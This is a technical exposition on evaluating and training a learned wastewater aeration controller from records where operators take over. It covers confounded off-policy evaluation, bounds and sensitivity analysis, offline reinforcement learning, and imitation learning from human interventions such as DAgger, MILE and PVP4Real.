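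*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes observing a condition from imposing it. The automatic hours give $\mathbb{E}[c\mid m=0]$, the average cost when the controller happened to be on, but the engineers want $\mathbb{E}[c\mid \mathrm{do}(m=0)]$, the average cost if someone left it on in every hour.

Retailers have a milder version of this problem. When a shop sells out, the retailer never learns how many more customers would have bought. *Offline Dynamic Inventory and Pricing Strategy* (2025) points out that standard offline learning fails on such data, partly because the reward is missing wherever demand was censored. But the retailer still knows that demand at least matched the stock, whereas a takeover doesn't even establish that the controller would have done badly.

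### Weighting the automatic hours

Suppose, for illustration, that the controller costs 10 per dry hour and 60 per storm hour, counting electricity and the price put on ammonia. Its true average over the 1,000 hours is

$$\frac{900\times10+100\times60}{1000}=15$$

An engineer who averages only the automatic hours gets

$$\frac{855\times10+20\times60}{875}=11.1$$

This is 26% too low, because storms make up 10% of all hours but only 2.3% of the automatic ones.

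Inverse-probability weighting corrects the mix. The engineer estimates $e(s)$, the chance that operators leave the controller on in state $s$, and divides each automatic hour's cost by it:

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{t:\,m_t=0}\frac{c_t}{e(s_t)}$$

Operators leave the controller on in 95% of dry hours and 20% of storm hours, so each automatic storm hour represents five storm hours. The estimate becomes $(855\times10/0.95+20\times60/0.20)/1000=15$, the correct value.

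It is correct only on average, though. If storm costs have a standard deviation of 30, twenty independent hours estimate the storm average to within about 13 and the overall average to within 1.3. Hours from the same storm are not independent, so if the twenty came from three storms, the real uncertainty is considerably larger. If operators had taken over in every storm hour, $e$ would be zero and no weight could make up for the missing data.

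The more serious assumption is that takeovers depend only on the recorded state and chance. Suppose that half the storm hours are mild and have a cost of 30 under the controller, while the other half have a cost of 90 because the rain flushes a bacteria-slowing substance from an industrial estate into the sewers. The average is still 60. No instrument measures the substance, but a field crew smells it and phones the control room. The operators leave the controller on for 20 of the mild hours and take over in all the other storm hours. The weighted estimate is then $(9{,}000+20\times30/0.20)/1000=12$. The automatic data cannot reveal the error, because a plant with only mild storms would produce the same data.

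In *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how this kind of mistake affects off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well another would perform. They studied records that stop early, as an automatic run does at a takeover. Missingness is ignorable if recorded information fully explains it, and nonignorable if it depends on the unrecorded outcome. They prove that a value estimate fitted only to the recorded steps stays consistent when the missingness is ignorable. This result is compatible with the 11.1 above because their method estimates values state by state. The tank's separate averages for dry and storm hours were also right, and the error came from mixing them in the wrong proportions.

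In the simulation, runs were more likely to stop after a high reward. Estimates that ignored this had an average bias of about −0.6. Their nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 90% of the time with 500 runs but only 82% with 1,000, because the additional data narrowed the intervals around the wrong number. Weights that accounted for the dropout cut the bias to 0.02 or less and brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%. At the tank, the bias would have the opposite sign, since takeovers remove the expensive hours from the data and make the controller look too good.

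The weights in that simulation depended on a shadow variable, a recorded variable that is related to the missing outcome but does not itself affect whether the outcome is missing. Wang and colleagues stress that one can't tell from the recorded data whether missingness is ignorable, so any judgment must rest on knowledge of the setting. At the tank, this means asking the operators why they take over. The correction matters less in some settings. In hospital records of sepsis patients, about 72% of whom had incomplete treatment records, weighting raised the estimated value of one policy only from 5.00 to 5.12, with a standard error of 0.61.

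Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, use the next state as the shadow variable. They treat cases where the action took place but nobody recorded its reward, and where the chance of a missing reward depends on its size. From the steps with recorded rewards they learn a function $b$ of the state, action and next state that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[b(s,a,s')\mid r,s,a]=r$$

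and they use it to fill in the rest. In simulations with 20% to 80% of rewards missing, their estimates kept improving as data accumulated, while the simple and weighted estimates levelled off with a bias that didn't go away.

This could help a plant whose operators are too busy during upsets to take laboratory samples, because later readings contain information about the missing ammonia value. It can't recover what the controller's cost would have been after a takeover, because the operator's setpoint then determines the next state.

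Treating each hour separately also ignores how an operator's actions affect later hours. An operator who brings ammonia down during a storm and then switches back to automatic leaves the controller with a tank in better condition than it would have had otherwise, so its next few hours cost less. *Physical AI* recommends that robot logs keep autonomous, human and resumed segments apart, and that a task completed after an intervention count as assisted even if the robot finished it alone. An engineer could likewise flag the first hours after each takeover ends and check whether the estimate changes without them.

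### Modelling the operators' choice

James Heckman, an economist, developed a method for the case where unrecorded knowledge drives the selection. His application was wages, which economists observe only for people who have jobs. For the tank, the model has two parts. The operator leaves the controller on if $k(s)+v>0$, where $v$ stands for everything unrecorded that affects the choice. The controller's cost is $\mu(s)+u$, where $u$ stands for everything unrecorded that affects the cost. If $u$ and $v$ jointly follow a bell curve with correlation $\rho$, and $u$ has standard deviation $\sigma$ and $v$ has 1, then

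$$\mathbb{E}[c\mid\text{on},s]=\mu(s)+\rho\sigma\lambda(s),\qquad\lambda=\frac{\phi(k)}{\Phi(k)}$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and cumulative probability. The factor $\lambda$ measures how selective the operators are. It is 0.11 when they leave the controller on 95% of the time and 1.40 when they do so 20% of the time, so the correction is small in dry weather and large in storms.

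To estimate $\rho\sigma$, the engineer needs something that changes how often operators take over but doesn't affect what the controller would cost. Differences in habits between shifts might work. Suppose that storm costs do follow a bell curve, that shift A leaves the controller on in 35% of storm hours, where it costs 44 on average, and that shift B leaves it on in 5%, where it costs 29. Then $\lambda$ is 1.06 for shift A and 2.06 for shift B. The average cost falls by 15 when $\lambda$ rises by one, so if the controller stayed on in every storm hour, its average cost would be $44+15\times1.06$, or about 60.

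The estimate depends on the shape of the curve, because it extrapolates from 35% and 5% to 100%. It also assumes that both shifts face the same storms. If B works nights, when the load is lighter, part of the gap between 44 and 29 is due to the load, not selection.

*A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025), written for telecoms engineers, lists both Heckman's correction and inverse-probability weighting as standard remedies for selection on unobserved variables, but only Heckman's correction is designed for that. Inverse-probability weighting with only the recorded variables gave 12 in the example above.

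### Worst-case bounds

Charles Manski, another economist, argued for finding out what the data imply before adding assumptions about the missing part. Suppose only that an hour under the controller can't cost less than 0 or more than 100. The 875 automatic hours cost 9,750 in total. If the 125 missing hours had all cost 0, the average would be 9.75, and if they had all cost 100, it would be

$$\frac{9{,}750+125\times100}{1000}=22.25$$

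So the true average lies between 9.75 and 22.25. If operators leave the controller on only in mild storms, the bounds become 9.15 and 21.65, and 15 still lies between them. The bounds are valid regardless of what the operators knew.

The width of the bounds equals the share of missing hours times the range of possible costs, here 12.5% of 100, and a longer record doesn't narrow them. For storms alone, where 80% of hours are missing, the bounds run from 12 to 92, so they are nearly uninformative.

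The bounds can still be enough to choose between controllers. If the old fixed-setpoint loop cost 24 an hour on average under the same weather, the learned controller is better even in the worst case, but if the old loop cost 18, the bounds don't show which is better.

A modest extra assumption tightens the lower end of the range. The hours operators take over would presumably have cost, on average, at least as much under the controller as the hours they leave alone in the same weather. The weighted estimate is then a lower bound, and the range for the mild-storms-only record becomes 12 to 21.65. Reporting "at least 12" is therefore much safer than reporting 12.

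### Sensitivity analysis

Between weighting, which assumes no hidden knowledge, and worst-case bounds, which allow any amount of it, an engineer can ask how much hidden knowledge it would take to change the conclusion. Ishikawa, He and Kanamori (2023), in *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference*, build on a version that Tan introduced in 2006. It limits how far the odds of leaving the controller on can move once the hidden information is included:

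$$\frac1\Gamma\le\frac{e(s,z)/(1-e(s,z))}{e(s)/(1-e(s))}\le\Gamma$$

With $\Gamma=1$, hidden information has no influence on the odds of an override, and the weighted estimate stands. With $\Gamma=3$, hidden information such as a phone call can triple those odds or cut them to a third.

For the tank, this limits how much the overridden hours can differ from the automatic ones. If operators leave the controller on in 16 mild and 4 severe storm hours, a fifth of the automatic storm hours cost 90. With $\Gamma=3$, between 6.7% and 60% of the overridden storm hours would have cost 90, so their average cost lies between 34 and 66, and the overall average cost between 12.6 and 15.1. That range just includes the true value. With $\Gamma=2$, the range would be 12.7 to 14.2, which excludes it.

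The table applies each method to three habits the operators might have. The true average is 15 in every row.

| Storm hours left automatic | Automatic hours only | Weighted | Sensitivity range, Γ = 3 | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mild, 10 severe | 11.1 | 15.0 | 13.4–16.6 | 9.75–22.25 |
| 16 mild, 4 severe | 10.7 | 13.2 | 12.6–15.1 | 9.39–21.89 |
| 20 mild | 10.5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 9.15–21.65 |

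In the bottom row, the sensitivity range is a single number, 12.0, however large $\Gamma$ gets. The method can only change the proportions of costs that appear in the automatic hours, and a cost of 90 never appears there. Operators who never leave the controller on in a severe storm violate the model's assumption for every finite $\Gamma$. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that an estimate with a narrow range can be trusted despite the confounding. This holds only if the controller has sometimes run in every kind of condition that matters, including kinds nobody recorded.

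$\Gamma$ is also awkward to choose. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) calls the choice an important unresolved issue and illustrates two ways to calibrate it, one using the recorded variables as a guide. An engineer could leave the weather out of the model of takeovers and see how far the odds move. At the tank, the odds of automatic running are 7 to 1 overall and 1 to 4 in storms, a factor of 28. If the crew's phone calls influence operators as much as the weather does, $\Gamma$ should be 28, and the range in the middle row widens to between 12.3 and 16.9. Operators could probably say in one conversation whether that comparison is reasonable.

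Hidden knowledge that affects a long series of decisions is harder to handle, because the uncertainties can multiply. If each of eight quarter-hour decisions could be off by a factor of 1.5, two hours of operation could be off by a factor of about 26. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gets useful bounds by assuming that confounding affects mainly one decision in the sequence. This assumption fits a takeover fairly well, but not a clamp that someone adjusts through the night. In a takeover, the operator often makes one informed decision, to switch the controller off, and the next several hours follow from it. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) deals with processes that run indefinitely, as most plants do, but demonstrates its bounds on a small grid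 world.

In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) derived an estimator for sharp bounds, the tightest that the assumptions allow, without the unstable optimisation that earlier methods needed. They extend it to the question of whether a new policy improves on an existing baseline. Plants usually need that comparison, since the alternative to the learned controller is an ordinary control loop or the operators.

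### What an offline-trained policy does in the gap

So far the engineers have only been grading the controller. When they retrain it on the same record, the missing hours affect its decisions. (The algorithm also has to score the moment when each automatic period ends, and that choice influences whether the controller learns to avoid takeovers.)

The policy may extrapolate to actions the data don't cover, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the central danger of offline learning. If every storm hour in automatic mode was mild, the algorithm will estimate that a low oxygen setpoint in a storm costs about 30 an hour. The policy will then keep choosing that setpoint in severe storms, where it costs 90.

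This does not show up in training statistics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a small example in which an engine has low or high mileage and the owner keeps or replaces it. The data cover every combination except replacement at high mileage. If the estimate for that combination is 10 units too high, the algorithm can satisfy its equations exactly on the other three while its values for them are wrong by 7.4 to 9.0 units. All the true values lie between 4 and 5.4.

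The same survey compared two methods trained on 2,000 steps recorded from an optimal policy in an investment model. Because the policy had settled near a steady state, the data covered only 11 of 4,795 possible state–action pairs. One method fitted the recorded steps about 1,500 times more closely than the other, but their errors over the whole problem were nearly the same (7.38 and 7.31). Neither chose the best action in more than about 8% of states. A plant historian's data have narrow coverage for the same reason, so a good fit to them is weak evidence that a controller will cope with a storm.

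The other possibility is that the policy copies the operator. Pessimistic algorithms avoid the worst extrapolation by assigning lower values to actions with little data. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), they can compete with any policy that the data cover well. In storms, only the operators' policy has much coverage, as it accounts for 80 of the 100 hours. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline learning theory, describes the goal under such narrow coverage as matching the recorded behaviour, not finding the best policy.

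Matching the operators would be a respectable result if the controller also had the information they receive by phone. Suppose they enter 1.6 mg/L in the 30 mild storm hours they take over and 2.8 mg/L in the 50 severe ones. A policy that can't tell mild storms from severe ones and imitates the average will choose about 2.35 mg/L in both, which wastes electricity in mild storms and supplies too little air in severe ones.

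*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) shows how hidden knowledge can also make an action look better than it is. In its example from the video game Pong, an expert player hits the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. A learner that can't see the opponent treats central shots as good in general. Similarly, the tank's operators might choose a low oxygen setpoint in a storm only when a crew has phoned to say it is diverting the flow. A learner with no record of the call would treat low setpoints as safe in storms.

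Their remedy is in effect a worst-case bound applied at every step. They state it for rewards. Rewritten for costs, the upper bound on the cost of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\bar Q(s,a)=P(a\mid s)\Big(\tilde c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{a'}\bar Q(s',a')\big]\Big)+\big(1-P(a\mid s)\big)\Big(c_{\max}+\gamma\max_{s'}\min_{a'}\bar Q(s',a')\Big)$$

Here $P(a\mid s)$ is the share of recorded cases in state $s$ in which someone took action $a$, $\tilde c$ is the action's average recorded cost in that state, and the expectation is over the recorded next states. The algorithm uses the recorded costs and next states only for that share of cases. For the rest, it uses the highest possible cost and the worst next state. With a single step, leaving the controller on in a storm gives $0.2\times60+0.8\times100=92$, the same upper bound as before.

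Li and colleagues tested this on 12 Atari games with part of the screen hidden from the learner but not from the expert. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, their method averaged 1.04, while a standard algorithm trained on the same kind of data scored 0.10. A standard algorithm that played the masked games itself scored 0.13. It started to improve after about three million steps, three times the length of the test.

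Gains like that are unlikely at a plant. According to the paper, a Pong player can win without seeing the hidden parts of the screen, so a policy that ignored them could still play well, but a plant's policy can't treat the water well if it ignores a toxic discharge. The algorithm also drew fresh games from the expert throughout training, whereas storms give an operator something to demonstrate only a few times a year.

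Recording even part of the hidden information may help more than a better algorithm. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulated decisions that depended on a hidden factor, such as a doctor's knowledge of a patient's sensitivity to a drug. A policy given a slightly noisy stand-in for the factor kept its performance as the confounding grew stronger, while a standard policy got worse. Siang and colleagues point out that shift handover logs and alarm data already flag abnormal conditions. If the tank's operators could press a button marked "field crew reports discharge", some of $z_t$ would become an ordinary input. The engineers would also find out that the controller had never run in those conditions.

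### Leaving the controller on by design

The direct remedy is a cautious version of the retailers' experiments, in which the controller keeps running in a random share of the hours when operators would have taken over. The engineers then know exactly how likely it was to keep running, and no hidden knowledge can influence that probability. There is no published plant trial to draw on, so the following design is a proposal.

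The engineers and operators first agree on what counts as low risk. They might require ammonia far below the permit limit, a second working probe, no reported discharge and an operator at the desk. When an operator requests a takeover under these conditions, the software draws a random number and, one time in three, asks the operator to leave the controller on for another hour. The operator can refuse, and can still take over at any moment. The log stores the draw, its probability, any refusal and the cost of the hour.

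Operators must be able to refuse for safety, but their refusals reintroduce selection bias. If they refuse whenever they are worried, the completed hours are again the easy ones. The engineers should therefore compare all the hours in which the software asked with all those in which it didn't, because only the asking was random. That comparison is fair, but it measures the effect of asking. There are still no data on how the controller would have performed in the refused hours.

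For the record with only mild automatic storms, the best case for such a trial is that all 45 dry takeover hours and all 30 mild-storm takeover hours qualify, nobody refuses, and sampling error is negligible. The engineers would then know that those 75 hours would have cost 1,350 in total, and the worst-case bounds would shrink from 9.15–21.65 to 10.5–15.5. All the remaining uncertainty would come from the 50 severe-storm hours, which the low-risk rule excludes.

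A step test or simulator run could fill in part of that, although a simulation of a severe storm is only as reliable as the storm data behind it. Another option is to extend the low-risk definition gradually, starting with the first half hour of moderate storms. Each extension provides information about conditions slightly worse than those the controller has already handled.

*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) gives some indirect support for randomising. In job scheduling, policies trained on random solutions benefited from data showing what happens after choices a good scheduler would never make. A conservative algorithm trained only on expert data can't tell bad actions from untried ones. However, the advantage shrank or reversed when the data lacked complete sequences or the reward didn't match the objective. Takeovers cut sequences short, so a controller will learn more from randomly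 chosen hours if they come in long unbroken stretches. A change in the tank's aeration can take hours to show its full effect, so a one-hour extension may end before any harm is visible.

The results also go out of date when the policy is updated, because an update can change what the controller does in a storm. If the engineers retrain the policy every month, the 20 automatic storm hours may come from several versions of it, none of which is still in use.

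## Learning from what the operator did

During a takeover, we can't see what the controller would have done, but we have a record of what the operator did instead. The tank's 125 manual hours contain operators' setpoints for 500 quarter-hour steps. An engineer could use imitation learning, which treats each setpoint as the right answer for its conditions and trains the controller to reproduce it. This method needs no cost function or estimate of how other setpoints would have turned out, but it assumes that the operators' choices were worth copying.

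### Why a copied policy drifts

The simplest version, behaviour cloning, fits a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$ to the recorded pairs of state and action:

$$\min_\theta\sum_{t:\,m_t=1}\left(\pi_\theta(s_t)-a_t^H\right)^2$$

Lin and colleagues suggest getting a learned controller's starting policy this way, from a plant's historical records.

Once the clone runs the plant, its small errors can compound. Suppose operators have always kept ammonia below 2 mg/L, but the clone sets the oxygen a little too low and ammonia rises to 2.5 mg/L. The operators' records don't cover that state, so the clone has to extrapolate to choose its next setpoint, which may well be worse.

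Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the clone's action differs from the expert's, measured in the states the expert visits. If each of $T$ steps costs between 0 and 1, the clone's expected total cost $J(\pi)$ satisfies

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_H)+T^2\varepsilon$$

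where $\pi_H$ is the expert's policy. The square appears because there are $T$ chances to make a first mistake, and one mistake can spoil all the steps after it. For a day of 96 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound allows 92 units of extra cost out of a possible 96, so it guarantees almost nothing. Few tasks are that unforgiving, but some do reach the bound.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the expert's answers in the states that the learner gets itself into.

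1. Clone the expert's records.
2. Run the new policy and record the states it reaches. The expert may make some of the moves in early rounds.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds, the best of these policies satisfies

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_H)+uT\varepsilon+\text{constant}$$

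Here $\varepsilon$ is the learner's error rate in the states its own actions lead to, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If operators could repair any mistake with only 2 units of added cost, $u$ would be 2 and the term that grows with $T$ would be 1.9 for the day instead of 92. If a mistake could kill the bacteria, which take weeks to grow back, $u$ would be about as large as $T$ and the advantage would disappear.

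Robotics researchers found step 3 impractical. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) points out that a 30-second task at 20 commands a second needs 600 answers. The tank makes only 96 decisions a day, so an engineer could easily ask an operator what they would have entered in the two hours before a takeover. The answers would be less reliable than real moves, though, because the operator gives them without watching the oxygen respond and already knows how the storm turned out.

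### Letting a person decide when to step in

Between 2018 and 2022, several methods replaced this labelling with takeovers. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) developed the first, *HG-DAgger*, for driving. A person watches the policy drive, takes over when it gets into trouble, steers back to safety and returns control. Only the person's actions during these recoveries are added to the training data.

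Kelly and colleagues had a car weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. They compared cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger. Each method started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 recorded actions, and added about 2,000 more actions in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned fastest and most steadily. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had control more of the time, possibly because drivers chose worse actions when the car didn't respond to them.

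HG-DAgger also produces a warning signal. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks and logged how much the networks disagreed at each takeover. They averaged the last quarter of these entries and considered the policy unreliable when disagreement exceeded that average. A plant could calculate a threshold the same way from its own takeovers.

The HG-DAgger paper warns against using the method where the expert can't quickly recognise danger and react. The tank's fouled ammonia probe is such a case, because an operator might take 40 minutes to notice it.

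HG-DAgger discards the controller's moves. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that retraining without them can substantially change the controller's behaviour and introduce new kinds of mistakes. Their method, intervention-weighted regression (IWR), imitates both the person's moves and the controller's, but draws half of every training batch from the takeovers. They reason that people step in at the hard parts of a task, so those parts should get extra weight. On simulated robot arms, IWR did better than several alternatives at threading a rod through a hole and loading a coffee machine.

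At the tank, equal halves would give each manual hour seven times the weight of an automatic one. Operators' setpoints would make up 97% of the storm examples, which may be reasonable, but their share of the dry-weather examples would rise from 5% to 27%. Suppose operators hold 2.0 mg/L in dry weather while a technician cleans the probe, and the controller averages 1.2. A clone whose inputs don't show the cleaning would settle near 1.4 and waste air all year. Engineers would need to remove maintenance takeovers from the data before training.

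Spencer and colleagues introduced Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) in 2020. According to *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025), EIL imitates the person's actions and the controller's uninterrupted actions, which it treats as good enough. It lowers the score of actions that led to a takeover so that the policy avoids them, and someone has to tune the setting that determines which actions those were. Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a small racing robot on a rectangular track. Mandlekar and colleagues note that it handles only a fixed list of actions, not a continuous range such as 0.8 to 3.0 mg/L.

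*ReIL* (Parnichkun, Dailey and Yamashita, 2022) combines imitation with reinforcement learning because a policy trained by HG-DAgger stops improving once it no longer needs corrections. The method stops counting the learner's rewards when a person takes over, since crediting the learner with rewards the person earns afterwards would make moves that provoke a takeover look better than they are.

### MILE: a model of when people intervene

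None of these methods contains a model of why a person steps in at one moment and not another. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, supply one. They assume that a person intervenes when their own intended action seems sufficiently better than what they expect the robot to do. The person has to guess, because robots rarely announce a move in advance. With $\hat\pi$ for the person's expectation of the robot and $k$ for the effort of intervening, the probability of an intervention is

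$$P(m=1\mid s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_H}\Big[\Phi\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat a\sim\hat\pi}\big[\ln\pi_H(a\mid s)-\ln\pi_H(\hat a\mid s)\big]-k\Big)\Big]$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal cumulative probability. The logarithms come from a further assumption, that people choose better actions exponentially more often. The difference between two log-probabilities then measures how much better one action is than the other.

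Suppose only two oxygen setpoints are available in a storm, and an operator would choose 2.6 mg/L with probability 0.9 and 1.0 mg/L with probability 0.1. The operator expects the controller to choose 1.0, and $k$ is 1. When the operator has 2.6 in mind, its advantage is $\ln 0.9-\ln 0.1=2.2$, and the chance of a takeover is $\Phi(1.2)$, or 88%. When they have 1.0 in mind, the advantage is zero and the chance is $\Phi(-1)$, or 16%. The overall chance of a takeover is 81%. It would be 52% if taking over were more trouble, with $k=2$. If $k$ were still 1 but the operator expected the controller to choose 2.6, it would be only 14%.

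MILE trains two neural networks together. One represents the person's expectation $\hat\pi$. The other is the policy $\pi_\theta$ that will eventually run the robot, and during training it also stands in for $\pi_H$ in the formula. If $\hat p_t$ is the predicted chance of an intervention at step $t$, the objective to minimise is $J=\tfrac12J_1+\tfrac12J_2$, with

$$J_1=-\frac1N\sum_t\big[m_t\ln\hat p_t+(1-m_t)\ln(1-\hat p_t)\big]$$

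$$J_2=-\frac1{N_H}\sum_{t:\,m_t=1}\ln\pi_\theta(a_t^H\mid s_t)$$

where $N$ counts all the steps and $N_H$ those in which the person acted. $J_2$ is ordinary imitation of the person's moves. $J_1$ rewards correct predictions of when they step in, and this is how the policy learns from quiet periods. If the operator in the example leaves the controller on despite the predicted 81%, that step adds a large penalty. Training can reduce it by making 1.0 mg/L more attractive to the policy.

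Korkmaz and Bıyık first tested MILE in simulation, on a lunar lander task and three robot-arm tasks. After one round of training on 5 to 15 attempts, it did best or tied for best on all four. This comparison favours MILE because the simulated person intervened according to MILE's own formula.

The more convincing test used a real WidowX arm and a real person. The arm had to fit an octagonal block through the matching hole in a box, with very little clearance, using webcam images and the gripper's position. The starting policy, cloned from 120 human-guided attempts, couldn't do it. In each of six rounds, the person supervised three attempts, taking over with a game controller whenever they wanted and then letting the arm resume. MILE reached an 80% success rate after four rounds, or 12 corrected attempts, while HG-DAgger, IWR and a similar weighted method struggled to improve.

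Korkmaz and Bıyık also recruited ten people to correct the same arm, who intervened in roughly 30% to 40% of steps. MILE's formula was better at predicting when they would intervene than a neural network trained on their earlier interventions, or a baseline that always predicted no intervention.

The formula uses only the present state, but people may wait to see whether a robot recovers by itself. It also assumes that they know what the robot is likely to do. In a control room, silence can also mean that the operator is busy elsewhere. If the operator in the storm example watched the tank only half the time, the chance of a takeover would drop from 81% to 41%, and MILE would count much of the extra silence as approval of 1.0 mg/L.

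### PVP4Real: learning during the correction

Peng and colleagues' method, PVP4Real, updates the policy continuously while a person supervises, and needs neither a reward nor a pre-trained policy. It learns a score $Q(s,a)$, where higher is better (unlike the costs used so far). Whenever the person takes over, training pushes the score of their action towards 1 and the score of the action the robot proposed towards −1:

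$$J^Q=\mathbb{E}\Big[m\Big(\big(Q(s,a^H)-1\big)^2+\big(Q(s,a^C)+1\big)^2\Big)\Big]$$

A second term spreads these scores to earlier steps, including those where nobody intervened:

$$J^{TD}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big)^2\Big]$$

The policy learns to choose high-scoring actions and to directly imitate what the person does during takeovers. Half of each training batch comes from takeovers, as in IWR.

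Peng and colleagues trained a wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged Unitree Go2. Each training run had 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes. They then ran 20 trials of each skill and compared the results with those of a clone trained on the same amount of human driving.

| Task and robot | Skill | Clone | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving along a corridor, delivery robot | Moving straight | 25% | 100% |
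| | Avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| | Avoiding a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| | Emergency stop | 60% | 100% |
| Following a person, delivery robot | Straight line | 100% | 100% |
| | Left curve | 60% | 80% |
| | Right curve | 60% | 100% |
| | Sudden stop | 45% | 85% |
| Following a person, Go2 | Straight line | 80% | 100% |
| | Left curve | 60% | 100% |
| | Right curve | 100% | 100% |
| | Sharp turn | 0% | 100% |
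| | Sudden stop | 80% | 100% |

The sharp turn is the clearest case of drift. Nobody demonstrated it in training, and the clone lost sight of the person and never recovered. The corrected policy had encountered such situations because its own mistakes had led to them. Cloning was the only other method tested on the real robots, so these trials don't show whether PVP4Real beats IWR or MILE. A perfect score in 20 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, which would be alarming in a plant.

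To use this method at the tank, engineers would have to compute the controller's proposals throughout each takeover, which many control systems don't do. Late in a long takeover, the storm may have passed and the controller may propose the same setpoint as the operator. $J^Q$ then pulls the score of that one action towards both 1 and −1, so the score ends up at zero. Engineers should leave out steps where the controller and operator agree.

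### What changes in a plant

Corrections accumulate slowly in a plant. The 2,000 steps that took a robot seven minutes would take the tank 500 hours, or three weeks. If storms last eight hours, the 1,000-hour record contains about 12 of them, and MILE needed that many corrected attempts to reach 80%. But the arm repeated one task with one block, whereas storms differ in size, season and what they wash into the sewers. Corrections also become rarer as the policy improves. In Kelly and colleagues' last round, the driver supplied fewer than planned because the policy no longer got into situations that needed correcting. Peng and colleagues' robots started with an untrained policy that made mistakes, which a plant couldn't allow.

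The delay between cause and effect is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the controller holds 0.8 mg/L for the first two hours of a storm, and the operator then takes over and enters 3.0. The eight low setpoints from those two hours caused the problem, but the methods treat them very differently.

| Method | What it does with the eight setpoints before the takeover |
|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Discards them |
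| IWR | Imitates them |
| EIL | Marks them down if its setting reaches back two hours |
| MILE | Counts them as steps the operator accepted |
| PVP4Real | Scores them only by what could follow |

On a robot, the moves before a takeover last a second or two, and imitating a few bad ones does little harm. At the tank, IWR and MILE would learn from two hours of bad decisions in every such storm. The operator's setpoint of 3.0 was also a response to the ammonia that had built up by then, so a policy that copies only the takeover learns to respond late. If someone had raised the setpoint at the start, 2.4 might have been enough.

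Operators also disagree with each other. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) notes that even the same person may respond differently to the same state, because people act partly from memory. Averaging their actions does little harm when operators prefer slightly different setpoints, but it is more dangerous when they use different strategies. If one operator handles a storm by raising the oxygen and another by diverting half the flow into a basin, a clone that controls both the air and the diversion would add some air and divert a quarter of the flow, which may not be enough of either. The clone should learn each strategy separately, or the operators should agree on one first.

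The most awkward difference is that operators often choose the safest setting when they override. An operator who will be blamed for a permit breach but not for the electricity bill has good reason to choose the maximum oxygen level. Suppose operators enter 3.0 mg/L in every storm they take over. On the tank's removal curve, a mild storm that brings in 7 mg/L of ammonia per hour needs an oxygen level of only about 1.2 mg/L. If the water can hold at most 9 mg/L of oxygen, delivering the same amount of oxygen at the higher level takes about $(9-1.2)/(9-3.0)=1.3$ times as much air. A clone would therefore use about 30% more air than necessary in every such storm.

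More takeovers are unlikely to correct this error. Operators step in when there is too little air, because ammonia rises and an alarm sounds, but nothing prompts them to step in when there is too much. Once the clone always chooses 3.0, the overrides stop, and HG-DAgger has nothing more to learn from. The override rate then looks excellent, even though the plant loses much of the saving that justified the controller.

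### Imitation in process control

In process control, the expert being imitated is often another controller. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes neural networks that imitate MPC because the networks compute each move faster and in constant time. An MPC can compute a move for any state on request, so it suits DAgger's original form better than a person does, but the survey found only a few applications on hardware, in areas such as power electronics, robotics and car control units. *Optimal Control Policies of a Crystallization Process Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has an agent imitate an expert's control of crystallisation, a step in purifying medicines, but it assumes the expert's policies are optimal.

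In *Using process data to generate an optimal control policy* (2021), Mowbray, Smith and colleagues tested what happens when the expert is mediocre. They simulated a heated reactor in which PID controllers adjusted the jacket temperature and the feed concentration to reach new setpoints. No operators took part, although Mowbray and colleagues suggest the method could learn from them too.

Their learner first infers a reward that would explain the recorded behaviour, then finds a policy that earns it. The reward is a weighted sum of six features, three for each of the two loops: closeness to the setpoint, accumulated error, and how fast the error is changing. The method assumes that a run $\tau$ with feature totals $\upsilon(\tau)$ occurs with probability

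$$p(\tau\mid\alpha)\propto\exp\big(\alpha^{\mathsf T}\upsilon(\tau)\big)$$

and adjusts the weights $\alpha$ until the policy's average feature totals match those in the records.

With 500 runs of a well-tuned PID controller, this took four rounds and produced a close match. The learner then trained further on the simulated process, this time with a reward for reaching the setpoint, and became faster than the PID controller, with less overshoot.

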